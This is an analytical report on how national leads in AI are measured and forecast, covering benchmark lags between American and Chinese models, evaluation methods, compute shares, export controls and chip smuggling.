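# Forecasting national leads in AI and military technology, and whether a lead can be lost for good

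## What it means for a country to be ahead in a technology

Governments, companies and researchers often say that one country is months or years ahead of another in a technology, and sometimes that the other can no longer catch up. In artificial intelligence (AI), the two countries are nearly always the United States and China, whose firms make almost all of the most capable AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training it on data. The frontier is the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date, and models at that level are called frontier models.

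In the spring of 2026, estimates of the American lead in AI ranged from almost nothing to about eight months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's AI institute, reported that the performance gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. On 1 May, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. Estimates also differed in the autumn. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put the gap at around 3%. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

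The two spring verdicts can both be right because they measure different things. Stanford HAI compared two scores from the same date on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. CAISI looked for the earlier date when American models first performed as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them, and included some it had kept unpublished so that developers could not train on the questions.

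### Three measures of a lead

People use the word "gap" for at least three quantities, which the economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, keeps apart:

- The **capability gap** is the difference in measured performance between leader and follower on the same day.
- The **calendar lag** is the time since the leader was where the follower is now.
- **Catch-up time** is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. Seen from the leader's side, it is the number of months the leader could stand still and remain in front.

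Engineers from two invented countries, Arden and Brevia, sit the same test. Arden's score has been rising by 10 points a year and is now 100, while Brevia's is 90. The gap is 10 points, and the lag is 12 months, because Arden passed 90 a year ago. If Arden stopped improving, Brevia would need more than 12 months to catch up. Part of Brevia's progress has come from spillover, meaning knowledge that passes from leader to follower through publication, copying, trade, staff moves or theft, and a leader that has stopped improving has less and less new knowledge to pass on. If Brevia's pace then averaged 5 points a year, its catch-up time would be 24 months.

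Over the next two years, Arden speeds up to 20 points a year, and Brevia follows by copying heavily. Arden then slows to 5 points a year and stops selling the chips that Brevia's researchers need, which makes Brevia more dependent on copying.

| | Start | Year two | Year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden's score | 100 | 140 | 150 |
| Brevia's score | 90 | 125 | 140 |
| Capability gap | 10 points | 15 points | 10 points |
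| Calendar lag | 12 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| Brevia's yearly pace if Arden stopped | 5 points | 6 points | 3 points |
| Catch-up time | 24 months | 30 months | 40 months |

Until year two the gap widens while the lag shortens, because Arden is gaining more points each month. Between years two and four the gap shrinks by a third, but the lag grows from nine months to two years because Arden has spent two years on its last 10 points. Ministers from the two countries could therefore truthfully make opposite claims in year four about whether Arden's lead had grown. Catch-up time lengthens throughout, since it depends on what Brevia could do without a moving leader to learn from, which has little to do with the current scores.

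All three measures can be read from one graph of capability over time, on which both curves rise and the leader's is above the follower's. The capability gap is the vertical distance between the curves today. The calendar lag is the horizontal distance from the follower's present point back to the leader's curve. Catch-up time is the horizontal distance from today to the point where the follower's curve would reach the leader's present level. The gap and the lag can be measured from recorded data, but catch-up time has to be forecast, and it assumes a halt in the leader's progress that may never happen.

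The horizontal reading, which measures a gap in time, is older than the AI debate. In *A Novel Methodology for Comparisons in Time and Space*, Sicherl proposed measuring distance in time as a complement to the usual static measures, and one of his examples was income per head in European regions. An OECD working paper, *New Understanding and Insights from Time‑Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, defines the overall disparity between two series as their distance in the indicator and their distance in time, taken together. The case of Arden and Brevia suggests why both are useful.

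How many months a gap in benchmark points represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that technique had advanced by 6 points a year. A 7-point gap therefore meant 14 months at the old pace and means six months at the new one. This conversion is only rough. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months and by 8 points, although four months at the average pace would amount to fewer than 5 points. (Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, because its developer publishes the parameters.)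 The mismatch probably arises because firms release models at intervals, so the frontier rises in steps rather than at a steady rate.

Percentages need even more care, because the zero on a rating scale like Arena's is arbitrary. Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7% is the 39-point gap between scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on this scale, which is modelled on chess ratings. If Arena's designers had set every rating 1,000 points lower, the same votes and the same 39-point gap would have given a figure of more than 8%.

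Catch-up time can also change while the gap stays the same. In Gan's illustration, which uses assumed inputs and does not estimate any real country's position, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both countries then agree to stop improving their models but keep adding compute, the chips and data centres that firms use to train and run AI. Two years into the pause, the gap is unchanged, but a follower that secretly resumed work would close it in 5.74 months because it has many more chips.

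In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calls the calendar lag the "backward-looking gap" and distinguishes it from a "forward-looking gap", the time the laggard will need to reach the current best. The forward-looking gap resembles catch-up time but differs in two ways. scaling01 extended the existing trend of Chinese models, with the Americans still advancing, and counted from the day the leading American model came out, so more than three of the estimated 11 months had passed before the post appeared.

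### Four kinds of lead

A country is ahead in invention if it reaches a capability first, and in production if it makes more of the technology, or makes it better or more cheaply. It is ahead in adoption if the technology's use has spread further through its economy or armed forces. A lead in fielded military force means that units in service can fight with the technology, which takes training, doctrine and supply as well as equipment. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but in 1940 German armoured divisions helped drive the British army off the Continent.

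Leads in AI are divided in the same way. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) compares the layers of industry that AI depends on and judges China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy. It judges the rich democracies, which it groups as "G7+", dominant in semiconductors, cloud computing and digital applications. It scores the two sides level on the models themselves. In adoption, China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), while private investment in AI is 23 times larger in the United States.

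One kind of lead contributes to another, but not in proportion. Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones late in 2024, by a modest margin in performance and a much larger one in use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) attributes the difference to the fact that people tend to choose the best open model when they can download any of them for free, so a narrow lead in invention can produce a wide one in adoption. This does not apply to fighter aircraft, which cannot be copied and distributed for free.

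The American and Chinese governments disagree about which kind of lead matters most. JPMorganChase describes American strategy as concentrated on the frontier and Chinese strategy as increasingly centred on deployment, and each government can point to the contest in which it does well. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian criticises the Washington debate for confusing these contests with each other and with inputs such as talent, data and electricity. Inputs can help a country gain a lead but are not leads themselves. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but on Qian's account it cannot turn the extra power into better models while it lacks advanced chips. Her criticism is fair for the frontier. For someone worried about factories or armies, though, deployment is the main concern, and a lead of some months in the best model may matter little.

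### When "country" means a few firms

Companies, not governments, build nearly all frontier models. Industry produced over 90% of the notable ones in 2025, according to the overview of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The "American" score in a comparison is the score of the best American firm. On Stanford HAI's chart of Arena scores, Anthropic scored 1,503 in March 2026, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Meta, also American, scored 1,335, well below Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

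This makes no difference to a hospital choosing software, which can buy from whichever firm is best, but it matters a lot for judging how secure a lead is. If Anthropic had withdrawn its model in March 2026, the best American score would have fallen by 8 points and still been 31 points above the best Chinese score. If all four leading American firms had withdrawn theirs, Meta would have had the highest remaining American score on the chart, and China would have been far ahead. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, makes a related point about China, contrasting three leading American firms with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms, where the failure of any one does the country little harm.

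National totals of compute don't show how much a single project has, which is what counts for building a frontier model. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts America's compute at five times China's but notes that many companies share each country's total. Google, probably the best supplied American firm, had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. Chinese firms together had 15%. If the Chinese state gathered two thirds of that into one project, the project would have 10% of the world's advanced compute, at least as much as OpenAI, and the national totals would be unchanged.

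Firms also decide who benefits from a lead. A government does not automatically control a model that a private company owns. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models openly, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which has made those models popular abroad, including in the United States. If China leads in open models, American firms can therefore use those models as soon as they are released.

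### Three strengths of claim

In year four, a Brevian official might have said of Arden "they are ahead", "they will stay ahead on present policy", or "we can no longer catch up whatever we do". These are three different claims, each more pessimistic than the last, and they need different evidence.

People can settle the claim "they are ahead" by measurement if they agree on the test. In the table, the claim is true on every measure. In the real world, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind.

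"They will stay ahead on present policy" is a forecast, and the table supports two different forecasts. Brevia has lately gained 7.5 points a year to Arden's 5, so if both trends continue, it will draw level in another four years. But much of Brevia's gain came from copying, which fades as the gap closes. In Gan's model, a follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Brevia would average only 3 points a year if Arden halted, well below Arden's current 5, so the model predicts that Arden will stay ahead. Forecasts for the actual rivalry also depend on which test is used. Chinese models pass American ones in late 2027 on one popular index and never on another, according to scaling01's trend lines.

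The forecast depends heavily on present policy. Ahmed ties the possible widening of the Chinese lag partly to American export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China by requiring firms to get government permission first, and to a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If a government relaxed either policy, the forecast would no longer apply, but this would not show that it had been wrong. The American company Anthropic, an interested party, also makes a conditional argument. It sets out two scenarios for 2028 and presents the American advantage as something Washington could preserve or squander.

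"We can no longer catch up whatever we do" is a claim about every policy the follower could adopt. It also needs a time limit, since almost any country might catch up within a century. The claim would be false if Brevia could raise its research to 10 points a year by building its own chip factories, even if the forecast under its present policy were discouraging. Proving the claim requires ruling out every option, including buying, copying, stealing, allying with other countries, and spending far more.

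In practice, speakers often combine different claims about a lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has described the United States as "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). The figure is a lag in calendar time. To conclude that every month counts, one also needs a forecast that the lag could run out and some reason to think that a country that lost the lead would find it hard to win back.

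## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI models

The newest estimates, from autumn 2026, place Chinese models roughly three to seven months behind American ones. According to Ahmed, Epoch AI places GLM-5.3, which the Beijing firm Z.ai released in August, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open-weight models trail by three to six months. Ahmed also gives recent scores on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing firm Moonshot AI, scores 47.

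Those scores can't be compared with the ones from late summer, because Artificial Analysis has since changed its method. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reported the earlier scores, which put GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 level at 60, three points below Claude Opus 5. The gap is now 18 points, which looks worse for China, but the new method is probably why the newer Kimi model scores 13 points lower than the older one. Many disagreements about the American lead arise because evaluators test different things or combine the results differently.

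### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark cannot track progress for long. When it is new and hard, most models score close to zero, and within a few years, sometimes months, the best ones score close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore joins many benchmarks on one scale, its Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, that each benchmark has a single difficulty, D, and that the model's score depends on the difference:

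score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a slope that differs between benchmarks. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and computed the best-fitting capabilities, difficulties and slopes. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because the method depends on overlap between the benchmarks used to test different models. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if other models share benchmarks with both.

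The equation uses only the difference between C and D, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is on Arena's scale. On Epoch AI's published scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

One number cannot fully describe a model, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Two countries could therefore have the same index score while one was well ahead in coding and the other in handling images. Still, the score agrees fairly well with a separate measure of how long a task models can complete, accounting for 85% of the variation in that measure on a logarithmic scale.

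Epoch AI measures the lag each day as the time since an American model first beat the best Chinese score. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averages seven months across every day since 2023. The shortest lag was four months, and the longest was 14, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the GPT-4 of March 2023.

### Working out a lag by hand

Anyone can recalculate the gap from Epoch AI's table of scores, which runs to December 2025. The best Chinese model of July 2025 was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, released on 25 July, with a score of 145.26. The first American model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, with 146.76. The Chinese lag on 25 July was therefore 100 days, or 3.3 months.

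By 31 December the best Chinese score had barely risen. It was 145.28, from Alibaba's September model, Qwen3-Max, so the lag was still counted from o3's release and had grown to 259 days, or 8.5 months. American firms had raised their best score from 148.75 to 153.99, which widened the capability gap from 3.5 points to 8.7.

| Date in 2025 | Best Chinese model | Score | First American model to reach it | Calendar lag |
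|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.33 | o1 (17 December 2024) | 1.1 months |
| 24 July | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 141.75 | o1 (17 December 2024) | 7.2 months |
| 25 July | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 145.26 | o3 (16 April 2025) | 3.3 months |
| 31 December | Qwen3-Max | 145.28 | o3 (16 April 2025) | 8.5 months |

The lag grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model, and it can fall suddenly when one comes out, as it did overnight on 25 July. The apparent trend therefore depends on the dates compared. China could seem to be slipping between January and late July, yet seem to have halved the American lead between 24 and 25 July. A fair comparison uses the same point in the release cycle each time, or an average over several cycles. Rankings have the same problem, because a model can fall when other firms release newer ones, as Kimi K3 did. It was third in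 the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The measured lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. A lag of 1.1 months in January 2025 is below Epoch AI's published minimum of four months. The two figures are consistent if Epoch AI counts from the release of the last leading American model that the Chinese model had matched or passed. For Alibaba's July model, that was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March with a score of 144.03. Counting from that date gives a lag of 4.0 months for July and 9.2 months for December.

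A larger uncertainty comes from the scores, which are estimates. The interval around Alibaba's score of 145.26 runs from 141.93 to 148.42. The July lag would be 7.2 months if the true score were at the bottom of that range, which o1 was the first American model to reach, and 1.5 months if it were at the top, first reached by o3-pro, released on 10 June. The same interval gives a December lag of 6.7 to 12.5 months. Qwen3-Max has an even wider interval, and at its upper limit of 153.20 the December lag would shrink to 1.4 months, counted from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. All these ranges treat the American scores as exact, although they are also estimates. The seven-month average is more reliable than the lag on any one day because it draws on many releases.

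### CAISI's estimate of eight months

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. Its method was much like Epoch AI's, but it estimated the difficulty of each task, not just of each benchmark. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 90% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

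| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (unpublished) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
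| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

Two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, are unpublished. CAISI built PortBench, whose tasks involve rewriting command-line tools in a different programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the ARC-AGI-2 questions private, though a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI also built CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 hard challenges on a hacking course platform at Arizona State University, and estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the tasks.

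DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of four percentage points on six of the benchmarks and by an average of 35 points on the other three (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2). CAISI weights the five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally. Applied to these nine benchmarks alone, that rule gives the three with large gaps half the total weight, because hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each while mathematics has three. Another equally defensible weighting would probably have produced a shorter lag.

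In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time, on benchmarks that the company chose. The model's estimated lag is therefore two months or eight, depending on who chooses the benchmarks.

A Russian-language article, takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), relays several objections to CAISI's work. One is that outsiders cannot reproduce the result while two of the tests are secret. That complaint is fair, though the tests have to stay secret to keep their questions out of training data. The article also says the gap is largest on those two tests, which is slightly wrong, because the largest gap is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and CAISI does not list that test among the two it withheld. Critics also dislike a filter that excluded every American model except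 GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model. CAISI applied that filter only when comparing prices, so it does not affect the eight-month estimate. One developer, who writes as Ex0bit, denies that there is any gap.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, whereas Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly constant one, and suggests that a government centre may have a political agenda. CAISI's text claims only that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which is less than its chart might suggest. To guard against bias, the centre committed to its benchmarks in advance, ran V4 Pro on the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result to check its setup. None of this resolves the question of weighting, which seems the most serious doubt about the figure.

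### Stanford's 2.7%

Stanford HAI bases its conclusion that the gap has "effectively closed" on votes from Arena, a site where visitors choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. Arena converts millions of these votes into ratings.

To get its 2.7%, Stanford HAI appears to have divided the best American rating by the best Chinese one: 1,503 / 1,464 = 1.027. Dividing the 39-point difference by the American rating would have given 2.6%. Neither percentage has any meaning on a scale with an arbitrary zero, but the difference does. The expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is

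share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the two ratings.

For d = 39, the power of ten is about 0.80, so voters would prefer the American model in 1/1.80, or about 56%, of contests between the two models, leaving ties aside. An 8-point difference, like the one between Anthropic and xAI in March, gives 51%, and the 168-point difference between Anthropic and Meta gives 72%.

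A result of 56 to 44 supports "effectively closed" as a description of what ordinary users notice, but it is weaker evidence about the hardest work. Many questions on a public website are easy enough for both models to answer correctly, and voters then choose on tone or layout. A point means about the same in odds on CAISI's scale as on Arena's, but Arena's 39 points measure how often people prefer one answer to another, while CAISI's 460 points measure how often each model solves a task with a right answer.

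### Britain's estimate for hacking

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the best open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber tasks (hacking and related skills). NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives the institute's range for most of 2025 as six to ten months. It presents the estimate as if it covered AI in general, and quotes an executive who expects the gap to vanish soon. However, the two ranges overlap, and the July estimate came only weeks after GLM-5.2's release in June. The lag was likely to be near a low point then, because it shrinks when a new open-weight model is released and grows until the next one.

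Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out in the same month, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in building a working attack from a known flaw in a program. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall and the top American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On 41 tasks involving the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, the leading American models gained full control of the target 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

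The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, so it can evidently perform every step but cannot yet combine them reliably. The average alone would not show this. The simulated company did not defend itself, so real attacks would be harder.

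TechInformed describes two limits of the comparison. Because of how Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their tests on it, and its overall estimate depends on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, although the public versions have them on. The comparison therefore measures what the models can do. The order might be different for what members of the public can get them to do, since NIST notes that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

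### How the gap varies by field

Kimi K3 did far better elsewhere that same summer. It topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, the first Chinese model to do so. In August it came sixth overall in a ranking by Nikkei Digital Governance of Japan and the American firm Weights & Biases, above the models of Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It came ninth in software development, 33rd for ethics and 70th for withholding inappropriate content. Rankings that mix ability with safety are of little use for judging a lead in capability.

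DeepSeek's models have remained strong in mathematics and weaker in hacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three earlier DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. By the following spring, DeepSeek was within three points of GPT-5.5 in each of the mathematics contests but 39 points behind in hacking. The hacking gap would matter to a defence ministry, even though a school could reasonably treat the two models as equals for tutoring algebra.

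Evaluators can even disagree about which Chinese model to measure. In November 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model was China's most capable when it was released. In Epoch AI's table it scores 145.05, slightly below the two leading Alibaba models, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

### Tuning to the tests

Developers know which benchmarks journalists and customers will look at, and can train models on similar material, which raises test scores more than general ability. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes this practice as standard at a remarkable number of firms, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind. The article accepts Z.ai's reported scores as genuine, but says the company's GLM-5.3 model is probably narrower than its rivals from Anthropic and OpenAI.

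If American and Chinese firms tune their models to public tests equally, both sets of scores are too high, but the estimated lag between them may be about right. It is wrong only to the extent that one side tunes more. CAISI's unpublished tests provide the most direct evidence that Chinese developers tune more, because DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on them than on most public tests. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower on the unpublished tests than on the mathematics contests, so the results could also mean that the unpublished tests are harder and leave more room for a gap to show.

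Choosing favourable tests is a simpler way to make a model look good. Moonshot AI published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, which chose its own tests, ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of the rest. Moonshot's selection therefore gave a broadly accurate picture in this case, except that it showed K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

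### Cost at equal performance

Comparing top scores ignores what the models cost to run. At about the time of GLM-5.3's release, it and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index, at $0.68 and $0.84 per task respectively. The American model Claude Opus 5 scored 63 but cost $2.34 per task, more than three times as much as GLM-5.3. An office with a million routine letters to process might well get more from the cheaper model, and estimates of the gap in months don't reflect this.

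Cost has moved in China's favour. In CAISI's tests of September 2025, an American model matched the best DeepSeek model's performance at 35% lower cost on average. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI compared the total cost of solving each task, counting only tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek's list price was more than twice OpenAI's for the text a model reads but about a quarter lower for the text it writes, so which model is cheaper depends on the task.

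### Models held back from release

All of these estimates depend on models that outsiders can test, but firms often have better ones that they have not yet released. In the worked example, o3 was such a model. Epoch AI's table lists its first publication date as 20 December 2024, almost four months before OpenAI released it. If the Chinese lag is counted from that date, it was 7.1 months instead of 3.3 in July 2025, and 12.4 months instead of 8.5 at the end of the year. These longer figures may be too high, because OpenAI may have released a different version from the one it first presented.

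What distorts the estimate is the difference between the two countries' delays. If progress is steady,

lag between unreleased models = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose that the lag between publicly released models is seven months, that American firms typically hold a model for four months before release, and that Chinese firms hold theirs for one. The lag between the best models inside the firms is then ten months. If both sides held their models for four months, the internal lag would be seven months, the same as the public one.

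Governments and safety concerns can lengthen the delay before a model's release. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 won praise in Silicon Valley for matching Claude Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks on its own. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was then still debating how Anthropic should release two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so GLM-5.2 was being compared with an American model that already had successors. Chinese firms have begun to wait as well. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because people might use the model for hacking. Longer delays on the Chinese side make the public lag overstate the real gap rather than understate it.

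## Using chips, money, talent and research output to predict who will lead

Test scores show which country leads now. To judge who will lead in a few years, analysts look at the inputs to AI: chips, money, electricity, researchers and published research. In a typical forecast of this kind, *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025), Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats, compared American and Chinese funding, regulation, talent, adoption, models and compute. Its analysts thought China unlikely to overtake the United States for any length of time by 2030. They put Chinese models three to six months behind and believed the lag was shortening. Eighteen months later, estimates run from three to seven months. The main forecast is holding so far, but the lag has not clearly shortened.

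### Compute

Compute should predict the quality of a country's best models a year or two ahead. A developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments to find better methods, and serve more customers, whose payments buy more chips. Researchers have found that a model's errors tend to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time its developer doubles the training compute. If two countries follow that rule and one always has seven times as much compute as the other, the gap between their models stays about the same, and compute alone will widen it only if that ratio grows.

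The American lead over China in AI compute has probably been growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a smaller share than in earlier years. China's share is larger when chips are counted by location. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts computing power that Chinese firms rent through the cloud, and puts the total at 2.7 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022), or about an eighth of the world's compute. Someone else at ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for its known workloads and got 2.8 million, though he admits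 to a good deal of guesswork. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because outsiders can see so little of the country's computing infrastructure.

These shares imply a lag in time. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If American compute grew at the same rate, the United States had as much as China has today when its own stock was 7.2 times smaller:

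compute lag = ln(72/10) / ln(3.3) ≈ 1.65 years

Compute implies a lead of about 20 months, or 18 if China's share is an eighth. Either figure is more than twice the average lag of seven months between the two countries' models. Compute has correctly predicted which country would lead, but this simple calculation greatly overstates the length of the lead.

Future compute depends on who can make chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading American ones, and Huawei is its main Chinese counterpart. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are only about a seventh as powerful on average, so its output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei has only about half of the Chinese AI chip industry's sales, but doubling its output to account for other Chinese firms would still leave China below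 8% of Nvidia's total.

Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Huawei has used stockpiled Samsung memory, smuggled memory and a slower Chinese type. Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out in 2026. By 2028, it expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as China can make for Huawei, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these differences would leave Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, the figure would rise to about 11%.

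Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* nevertheless assumes that China's share of world compute will rise from about 11% to around 15% by 2031. Both forecasts could be right if China imports, smuggles or rents most of its compute, or if its own production surges after 2028. A war or blockade around Taiwan could make either forecast wrong, because one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in America's AI data centres. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption in chip supply.

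### What export controls have done

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. American officials hoped to slow Chinese AI by making compute scarce. They were in a strong position to try. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment to the United States, Europe and Japan.

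The policy has since changed direction several times. The department tightened the rules in October 2023 and extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It relented that July, and in December President Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. By 22 April 2026 Nvidia had not sold a single H200 in China. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* quotes the American commerce secretary as saying that the Chinese government had not let its firms buy them. At least some of China's shortage in 2026 therefore resulted from Beijing's choice to protect its chip industry.

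Chinese firms also got round the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This combines an estimate of about 530,000, based on indictments and press investigations of chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains, with one of about 700,000, based on the number of black-market dealers in China multiplied by their likely sales. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered.

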